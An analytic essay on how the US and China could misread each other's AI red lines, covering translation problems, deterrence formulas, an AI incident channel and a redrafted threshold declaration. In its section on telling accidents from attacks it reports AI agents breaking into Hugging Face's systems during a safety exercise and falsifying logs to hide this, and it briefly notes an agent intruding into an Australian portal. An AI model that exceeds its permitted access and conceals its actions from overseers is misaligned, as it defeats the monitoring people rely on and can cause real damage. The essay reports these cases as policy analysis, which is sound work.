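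The Chinese concept of weishe could lower a. PLA officers learn to use threats for larger political aims, so they might assume that American threats work the same way and that one concession would lead to demands for more. This is a hypothesis. No study discussed here measures how Chinese officials estimate a or compares officials who learned PLA doctrine with those who did not.

A low value of a has a simpler explanation with better support. Xiao describes how Washington broadened its definition of national security, tightened export controls and put Chinese firms on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Someone who had never heard of weishe could see these steps and expect more of them.

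A low value of a may also be rational. As Delaney points out, it is hard to imagine anything the United States could say before gaining a decisive lead in AI that would bind it afterward, when other countries could no longer put pressure on it. He suggests that American developers could build a rule into their systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but he expects Washington to be reluctant to constrain itself. Mazarr's proposed promises not to attack AI programs have a similar weakness. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem on their own.

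### An American warning that Beijing takes for coercion

Suppose the White House declares, "The United States will not allow China to begin fully automated research toward super intelligence, and will take all measures necessary to prevent it."

In this invented case, American officials have a limited and defensive aim. They worry that researchers in China could lose control of a system that improves itself. They do not object to Chinese scientists using AI as an assistant, and they would leave China alone if it kept people in charge.

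The declaration's wording leaves much of its intended meaning unstated. The phrase "fully automated" is meant to allow AI-assisted research, but the declaration does not explicitly permit it. It also leaves out whether American companies will accept the same limit and what China can expect if it complies. The word "begin" implies that China has not started. If a Chinese laboratory has already handed over most of its research to AI, its managers will wonder whether they are supposed to wait, stop or go back to using more people.

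Translation could widen the demand from superhuman systems to AI in general. If the United States explains that its purpose is "deterrence," the translation could also sound like a plan to frighten China into obedience.

Chinese officials then compare the declaration with what they can observe. They see that Washington tightened chip restrictions in November 2026 without any assurance that a Chinese step would end them, and that American companies are automating their own research. They may also catch American hackers inside a Chinese laboratory's network but cannot tell whether the hackers came to check compliance or to prepare sabotage. They have no record of the White House meeting where American officials agreed on the narrow aim.

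Chinese leaders infer that Washington wants to keep China behind and that the ban on automated research is only the first demand. In the formula, this means a high C and a low a, so Beijing refuses and moves the work to a hidden site to protect it from attack. American intelligence discovers the site and concludes that China is secretly racing for dominance, even though Washington's warning led Beijing to hide the work.

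The chip restrictions, the two meanings of "super intelligence" and the Chinese complaint about containment that Xiao reports are all documented. The claim that Chinese officials would also see a narrow AI threshold as containment is an inference. They might understand the threshold exactly as Washington intended and reject it because it binds only China. Many Chinese strategists know the American definition of deterrence well, so they would probably catch a one-word mistranslation in a serious internal discussion.

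Beijing's suspicion that Washington wants to preserve the American lead could also be correct. An administration might have that aim and also want to prevent a dangerous project, without having decided which matters more. Better wording could separate the two aims only if Washington were willing to give one of them up.

### A Chinese warning that Washington takes for rhetoric

The opposite mistake could follow from this hypothetical statement by a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson: "If any country uses artificial intelligence to seek absolute superiority and harms China's sovereignty, security and development interests, China will not sit idly by."

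Suppose Chinese leaders have privately decided to sabotage any American laboratory that hands its research over entirely to AI, and the statement is their warning. They have kept it vague because they do not want to admit to preparing cyberattacks, and because a precise limit might also apply to Chinese laboratories.

The English translation is accurate, but Americans would find it hard to recognize their own policy in the condition. Few officials in Washington would say that they seek "absolute superiority" or intend to harm China's development; they would say that they want to stay ahead. Beijing has used the phrase about not sitting idly by before wars, but also in crises that ended without one. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that amounted to little, so the United States might wrongly conclude that China is bluffing.

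An American analyst who looked for evidence that a Chinese threat was serious would probably find little. Three of the six questions in RAND's test for such threats concern troop movements, exercises and weapons tests. Hackers can prepare to corrupt a training run without any of these. The analyst might detect an intrusion into the laboratory's network, but it would look like ordinary espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence services spy on their rivals' technology even when little is at stake.

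Washington therefore treats the statement as routine. It puts p at 0.2 in the formula, when the true figure is much higher. The laboratory continues. China then damages a training run, but the engineers blame their software. Chinese leaders now believe they have warned the United States twice, once in words and once by sabotage. When China openly attacks the data center's power supply, Americans see an unprovoked first strike on their territory.

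No available evidence shows that Beijing has made such a decision. Delaney estimates the likelihood that threats or attacks of this kind would slow American AI development by at least six months. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if only the United States built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would act forcibly enough to cause such a delay. If it acted, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These figures are one researcher's judgments, and multiplying them gives only a rough estimate because, as Delaney notes, China would be less likely to attack if it expected Washington to fight back.

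Even so, by his estimate, an American official who dismissed every Chinese warning about AI as talk would be ignoring a substantial risk. But an official who took every such warning at face value would raise false alarms, since Chinese officials regularly object to American technology policy. Beijing could distinguish a real threat from its usual complaints, for example by naming the forbidden activity and sending the message through someone who speaks for Xi, but a less vague threat would be harder to back down from quietly.

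Beijing could instead dismiss an American declaration as a president talking to voters, particularly if the threat appeared on social media and no agency followed it up. Washington could mistake a vague Chinese complaint about "development interests" for a threat to attack American laboratories. In the same volume as Kreps's essay, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong. A strike that could disarm a nuclear rival may be technically impossible, but a government that fears its rival will soon be able to launch one could still attack first. Misreading a threshold can create that fear even if neither country has built anything new.

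### The CNAS and Xiao Qian proposals

Two published proposals that use the phrase "red lines" are less threatening than the invented declarations. The American one is Daniel Remler's June 2026 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler wants American officials to worry less about how far China lags in AI and more about what Chinese AI can do. A Chinese system that could run a cyberattack without human help would endanger the United States even if American systems were better. He therefore recommends measuring specific abilities and thresholds. For example, officials could ask whether a policy would keep Chinese AI from being able to sustain certain kinds of autonomous cyber operations by 2028.

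Absolute thresholds like these would suit deterrence better than MAIM's limit on falling far behind, because a rival could tell where it stood without measuring the other side's progress. But despite his paper's title, Remler does not propose telling China that a particular ability will bring retaliation. His six recommendations are mainly about testing and sharing information, such as having the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model's release. He also supports tighter export controls and investment restrictions, and writes that the most effective policies "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI".

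A Chinese official who saw only the title could mistake the study for an ultimatum. The full text contains fewer threats than the title suggests, but possibly more cause for concern. It offers no step China could take to end the pressure, so it contains no assurance, and its stated aim is close to what Chinese critics mean by containment. This is Remler's view, and it would be a mistake to read it as US government policy. Remler is a think tank researcher who has left the State Department, and he complains that the government has not done enough of what he wants.

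Xiao uses "red lines" differently, to mark areas where a country will decline to cooperate, and attaches no punishment to crossing one. Xiao says both countries should identify sensitive areas in which cooperation is not feasible, recognize each other's lists, and then work together on less sensitive subjects such as AI safety principles. An American who saw only the section's heading, about "clear red lines for national security", could wrongly expect demands on the United States.

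Xiao explains the rivalry with the security dilemma, a concept from the American political scientist John Herz, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. That a Chinese scholar and an American one can describe the problem in the same terms is some evidence against a deep cultural barrier. But Xiao wants more cooperation on shared AI risks, while Remler calls such cooperation with Beijing "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety.

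Xiao also asks both governments not to keep expanding the areas they close to cooperation. This would raise *a* in the formula, because a country has less reason to accept one limit if it expects more to follow. A government that followed Remler's advice would find this hard to promise. He expects new dangers to appear as Chinese models improve, so the government would have to keep adding to its list.

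## Whether shared terms and direct channels reduce misreading

Xiao Qian and Daniel Remler would probably understand each other's papers and still disagree about how far the two countries should cooperate on AI. Someone who doubts that better translation would help could say the same of their governments. Washington received a clear version of China's warning in 1950 but did not believe it. Beijing knew in September 2026 that Washington wanted it to say "super intelligence", and declined. If officials already understand each other this well, a better glossary would clarify their disagreements without resolving them.

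Laboratory experiments by Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), give this objection some support. His 2015 study, summarized in HKU's *Faculty members*, compared two explanations for war in games where the balance of power was shifting. One was secrecy, where a player knew something its opponent did not, and the other was a commitment problem, where a player could not bind itself to keep a bargain. The commitment problem made conflict much more common, while secrecy made no significant difference. AI could create the same commitment problem if one government gained a decisive lead.

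But secrecy is different from misunderstanding, and the experiment did not test translation. In 2016 Quek found that misjudgment can arise even in a simple game. Players with a strong will to fight were more likely to give something up to show it, but their opponents did not back down as the players expected. A government could likewise make a sacrifice to show its resolve over AI and overestimate how much it had proved. The skeptic is probably right that words cause less trouble than distrust, but wrong to assume that the two sides otherwise read each other well.

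### Asking people to take the rival's view

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments with members of the Chinese and American publics. They wanted to learn whether people overlook how threatening their own country's defensive moves can look to the other side, and whether considering the other side's point of view helps.

Respondents in both countries showed signs of this thinking, and Chinese respondents showed more of it. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, often toward escalation. According to HKU, perspective-taking can backfire when people feel the rival threatens their identity or goals.

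An American who imagines how a US naval patrol looks from Beijing may decide that China is frightened and that Washington should be more careful. Another American may do the same and conclude that China is about to arm itself and that Washington should move first. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) reports that people who see the same action can move toward escalation or away from it, depending on what they already believe.

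In contrast, a later preprint, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), reuses data from surveys and experiments in the two countries and finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. It has not been peer reviewed, so it deserves less weight. Even in this analysis, nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, and did so more strongly among people who thought the other side was hostile.

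Reminding people of reasons for calm does not seem to help much either. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and mid-2023. It prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to reduce fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The last is the most relevant here because it is close to what advocates of mutual understanding want officials to learn.

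People can also misjudge someone else's fear even when they try hard to understand it. In an experiment by Landau-Wells with 839 Americans, half rated why they found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, using nine kinds of possible harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The others guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Guessers who also considered the issue dangerous did better than chance, while the rest were right less often than random answers would have been, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions made no significant difference.

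Everyone in that experiment lived in the same country, and nobody had a reason to deceive. If Americans who don't fear climate change can't work out why other Americans do, an American official who doesn't see technical lag as a danger could easily misjudge why a Chinese official does, even with a translation of the phrase.

Culture may add to the difficulty, but the evidence is mixed. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes an experiment in which a "director" tells a participant to move objects on a set of shelves. The director cannot see some of the objects, so the participant has to work out which one the director means. Of the American students, 65 percent asked for clarification or moved the wrong object, while only one Chinese student did. But in a similar experiment, British and Taiwanese adults made much the same errors. Working out which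 objects a colleague can see is also very different from judging whether a rival intends to attack.

### What surveys can show about leaders

National leaders may not reason very differently from survey respondents, although they have better information and have to live with the results of their choices. In a 2022 study, Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups' decisions. This makes the surveys more useful, but it does not show that China's top leaders would respond as the Chinese public did.

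Leaders also rarely decide alone. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues, tested the effect of discussion. Groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and they changed their minds less in response to new information. If the same is true of a national security council, its first reading of an AI threshold may be hard to correct. A later clarification would then help less than a clear original statement.

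The experiments therefore suggest that asking others for their views works better than imagining them. Abbe similarly recommends what she calls perspective seeking, meaning that officials should look for information that tests their assumptions about a rival instead of relying on their ability to imagine its point of view. Glossaries and direct channels can provide such information. Officials can also get it by watching how the rival responds, though this is harder than it looks.

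### Measuring Beijing's reactions by their tone

*China, DIME, and innovative deterrence methodology* (Fisher, Klein and colleagues, 2025) measures how Chinese state texts change in response to different kinds of foreign pressure. DIME stands for diplomatic, information, military and economic tools. The study covers about 1.09 million English-language texts published by *People's Daily*, *Global Times* and China's foreign ministry between April 2009 and December 2022.

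The researchers searched for terms connected with each tool. The military terms included joint exercises, arms sales and the AUKUS security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The information terms were mainly three nongovernmental organizations that criticize China's censorship or human rights record: Freedom House, Reporters Without Borders and Human Rights Watch. Software then scored each text by its positive and negative words. The table gives the average scores for texts that mention only one kind of tool.

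| Subject of the text | *People's Daily* | Global Times |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four tools | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Diplomatic | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Military | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Economic | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Information | −6.7 | −9.6 |

The table omits the foreign ministry because only one of its texts from this period fell into the information category, so the finding covers only two newspapers. Their articles about foreign critics were far more negative than their articles about military activity, which were slightly positive on average.

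Fisher and colleagues suggest several reasons. Foreign exercises may suit the Communist Party because they support its account of outside threats and encourage people to rally behind it. Chinese editors may want to appear calm, or may regard annual exercises as routine. Beijing may also respond to exercises with ships and aircraft rather than rhetoric.

Some of the difference in tone may come from the subject rather than from how strongly anyone in Beijing feels about it. An article that rebuts a report on censorship and detention has to use words like "abuse" and "false", while an article on a joint exercise can describe partners and cooperation. The military average also combines very different events. For Taiwan's annual Han Kuang exercises alone, 75 percent of *People's Daily* articles were negative, compared with 35 percent of its articles overall. The figure for Reporters Without Borders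 was 86 percent, not much higher than for Han Kuang.

The study covers what Chinese state outlets chose to tell foreigners, so it cannot show what Chinese leaders feared, what they told each other in Chinese, or whether any foreign action changed their decisions. It also provides little evidence about whether Beijing misread anything, because a government can be furious about criticism it understands perfectly.

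The study is mainly a warning for Americans trying to judge Chinese reactions to an AI threshold. Someone who judged Beijing's concerns by the tone of Chinese newspapers would conclude that a press freedom ranking worries it more than a rehearsal for the defense of Taiwan. The study also suggests that if a declaration combined an AI threshold with criticism of Chinese censorship, it might draw an angry response to the criticism, and Washington might learn nothing about how Beijing viewed the threshold.

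### What the nuclear glossaries left out

American and Chinese specialists have tried to agree on terms before. In 2008 the US National Academies Press published a joint committee's English–Chinese and Chinese–English glossary of nuclear security terms. In 2015 a working group of the five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published a glossary of key nuclear terms. China led that work, and Li counts it among the signs that Beijing had become more cooperative on disarmament.

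A bilingual glossary shows translators which word to use. "Deterrence" is usually translated as *weishe*, which can also include compellence, but a reader won't learn that from a correctly translated sentence. The five powers wanted agreed definitions, which could have exposed this difference, but according to The Diplomat, their glossary left out both deterrence and compellence.

The omission is understandable, because defining deterrence would have forced the five governments to settle a policy dispute over whether a threat to use nuclear weapons first is defensive. They can agree on the meaning of a technical term without giving anything up. Governments are often least willing to commit themselves on the terms that most need a shared definition.

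Li calls glossaries a useful first step but does not think they can remove misunderstandings that come from different beliefs and ways of analyzing security. An American would not learn from a definition of "missile defense", for instance, why a Chinese expert worries about the scientific lead that such research might bring. He suggests that the two countries' nuclear dialogues hold special sessions in which each side explains the reasoning behind its terms.

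The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao works, have begun similar work on AI terms in their unofficial dialogue. This work could help with *anquan*, because the participants can agree to say "accident" or "attack" whenever the distinction matters. But scholars cannot bind the officials who write declarations. For example, the American name for the whole field changed in September 2026 because the president preferred another one, and an earlier agreement among experts could not have prevented that.

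A glossary is still useful, even between governments that distrust each other, because it removes one reason for misreading and makes the remaining disagreement easier to see. If both sides write down that a particular demand means "stop" and not "do not start", Beijing may still reject it, but Washington will know that Beijing rejected a demand to stop.

### What the AI incident channel is for

The channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is meant to let one government tell the other quickly when an AI system has done something dangerous, before the other draws its own conclusions. This is a narrower purpose than a glossary's. VOA compared the channel to a hotline and asked several American experts what it would need.

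Their answers show how much the agreement leaves open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Australian portal in June would meet Triolo's test, but it might not meet Chan's unless it did serious damage.

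Triolo adds that each country would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notification and probably assign technical staff. Officials should take care not to confuse this threshold for sharing information with one that triggers retaliation.

According to public accounts, by early December the governments had still only agreed to create a channel, leaving the details for later talks. They had not publicly defined an "incident", named the offices that would send and receive messages, or said how soon a warning should follow an event. They also had not explained how they would protect sensitive information, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a tense period would depend on that protection.

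### Telling an accident from an attack

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides the incidents the channel might cover into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why the difference matters and is hard to establish. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs.

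Investigators normally treat falsified logs as a sign of intent. A large, coordinated intrusion by agents that cover their tracks looks like the work of an intelligence service. If the same agents had entered a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have had reason to suspect an American operation, and an American claim that the agents had escaped from a test would have sounded like an excuse.

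The American government might not have known about the escape in time to offer one. It would have depended on the company to report it, and falsified logs could have kept the company from noticing. A direct channel can carry a warning within minutes, but only after someone knows what the system has done.

A message through the channel would also have to be believable. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident, so the claim alone proves little. It is more persuasive if it arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion and includes the technical details needed to stop it, because a real attacker would lose its advantage by sending such a message. Shutting down the system responsible would help too. But the technical details could expose a weakness or reveal how capable a model is, and a government that fears this may withhold the evidence that would clear it.

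The distinction between accidents and attacks affects deterrence. If a Chinese laboratory accidentally damaged the American power grid, Beijing would need to know whether a prompt warning and help with repairs would spare it from retaliation. Otherwise it might stay silent and hope that nobody traced the intrusion, and its silence would make the accident look more like an attack.

Some incidents would leave little time for any of this. Sisson says communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. That rule is sensible, but it assumes both sides will accept calls in a crisis, and Beijing refused a call over the balloon in 2023.

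### The maritime talks as a model

Godek and Elmgren's paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a standing body to do the work that the September agreement leaves undone. The body would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterward.

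A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, with technical officials, companies, and military and civilian cybersecurity specialists. The two countries would build this structure in phases. Existing defense contacts would handle military AI in the physical world, including encounters between autonomous ships.

The design adapts the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defense ministries signed in January 1998. The agreement set up regular meetings for officers to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren argue from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks that are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides.

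The maritime talks began in 1998 and have lasted, but with interruptions. They did not prevent the 2001 collision near Hainan. In December 2020 Chinese officers failed to appear for a scheduled video session, and each side blamed the other. China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The two militaries continued to meet in 2025.

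Nobody knows how many collisions the meetings prevented, because safe encounters go unreported. The talks tend to stop when relations are worst, which is when a misread accident would be most dangerous. They stop partly because the two countries have long disagreed over whether rules for safe encounters legitimize American operations near China.

An AI dialogue could run into the same dispute. Americans might want to discuss how to report accidents, while Chinese officials raise chip restrictions. A narrow agenda would help only if both governments kept to it. They would also be wise to separate the emergency line from the regular meetings, so that Beijing could cancel a meeting in protest without cutting off warnings about a runaway system. The proposal's review function should have the same protection. After a confusing incident, it could show each government how the other had read its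 messages, which the survey experiments suggest people cannot work out by imagination.

### An unwritten promise about military AI

Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans will take part in military decisions made with AI, but there is no agreed text to check. Bessent described it both as covering "any" military decision and as covering only a "major" operation, and nothing in writing can settle which is correct. The two sides also have no agreed meaning of taking part. The phrase could describe an air defense officer who studies each target before firing, or one who has ten seconds to approve a list of 40 targets that a computer has chosen and so has little real control.

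Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said the PLA wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. A rule that requires a person to think about every decision would slow both the PLA and American forces. Each military therefore has a reason to interpret the promise loosely and to suspect the other of doing so.

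Suppose an American analyst later sees a Chinese exercise in which drones pick their own targets after a commander approves the mission. The analyst could call this a broken promise, and Chinese officers could answer in good faith that a human had made the decision. Without a written text, the two governments could not tell whether they remembered the promise differently or one of them had broken it.

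Two leaders can reach an unwritten understanding in an afternoon, without months of argument among their officials, and develop it later. Ambiguity also helped both sides in the 2001 letter, but this promise has to guide thousands of officers for years. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through some together would show the two governments where their understandings differ, with less danger than finding out in a crisis.

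### Writing a threshold that is harder to misread

A government that still wants to declare an AI threshold can avoid some of these problems in the drafting. The invented American declaration against "fully automated research toward super intelligence" could instead read:

> As of 1 January 2027, laboratories in both countries use AI to write software and run experiments, while people decide which models to train. The United States does not object to this work. It will respond if a laboratory in China lets AI systems design and train a more capable successor without a person approving each training run. The United States will end its response if the laboratory restores human approval. It will not use this declaration to demand other limits on Chinese AI.

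The first sentence states a baseline, which is what Washington believes is happening now. Chinese officials can use it to see whether they are being asked to hold off on new work or to stop work already under way. If a Chinese laboratory has already gone further, they will know that Washington is demanding a retreat, perhaps without realizing it, and they can decide whether to say so. A baseline can be wrong, and it may reveal gaps in American intelligence. But every threshold depends on some belief about the present, and an error is easier to correct once it is written down. Because the baseline is dated, both sides can also see that the text will need revision as research advances.

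The last sentence is an assurance meant to raise *a*, the term in the compliance calculation for the rival's estimate that complying will end the demands. It names a step that China could take and a response that Washington would reverse in return. Beijing may still doubt it, particularly if chip restrictions tighten the following month for other reasons. The assurance would have little effect unless it matched what the rest of the American government was doing.

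The assurance could also make compliance less humiliating. In a 2015 survey experiment in China that HKU describes, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways for a Chinese leader to justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above the baseline when, for example, the leader said conflict would harm China's development or accepted UN mediation, and fell below it when the leader backed down under American military threats. The draft would therefore be easier for Beijing to accept if Washington applied the same rule to American laboratories, because Beijing could then present compliance as a mutual safety measure. But Washington may be unwilling to limit its own research.

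Washington should also publish its own Chinese text at the same time as the English one. Otherwise news agencies and foreign ministry translators will choose the words, and the first version to reach Chinese leaders may be the one they remember. Preparing both texts together forces the drafters to notice that *anquan* covers protection from both accidents and attacks, and that *chaoji zhineng* could mean either all AI or a machine that surpasses humans. The draft above avoids both terms by describing an activity.

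Issuing a text in both languages at once does not guarantee that both sides will agree on its meaning. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, their joint communiqué said in English that Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used *chengren* (承认), which can mean "recognize" and is stronger than the verb in their 1972 communiqué. American officials relied on the English wording. The two governments have lived with this difference, but a similar difference over a threat of sabotage would be harder to tolerate.

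A drafter can look for such differences by giving the Chinese text to someone who has not seen the English and asking what it forbids, what it permits and what would end the threat. Chinese former officials and scholars in the unofficial dialogues could serve as readers, if Washington were willing to show them a draft. If their answers did not match what the drafters meant, the drafters could change the wording before either government committed itself in public.
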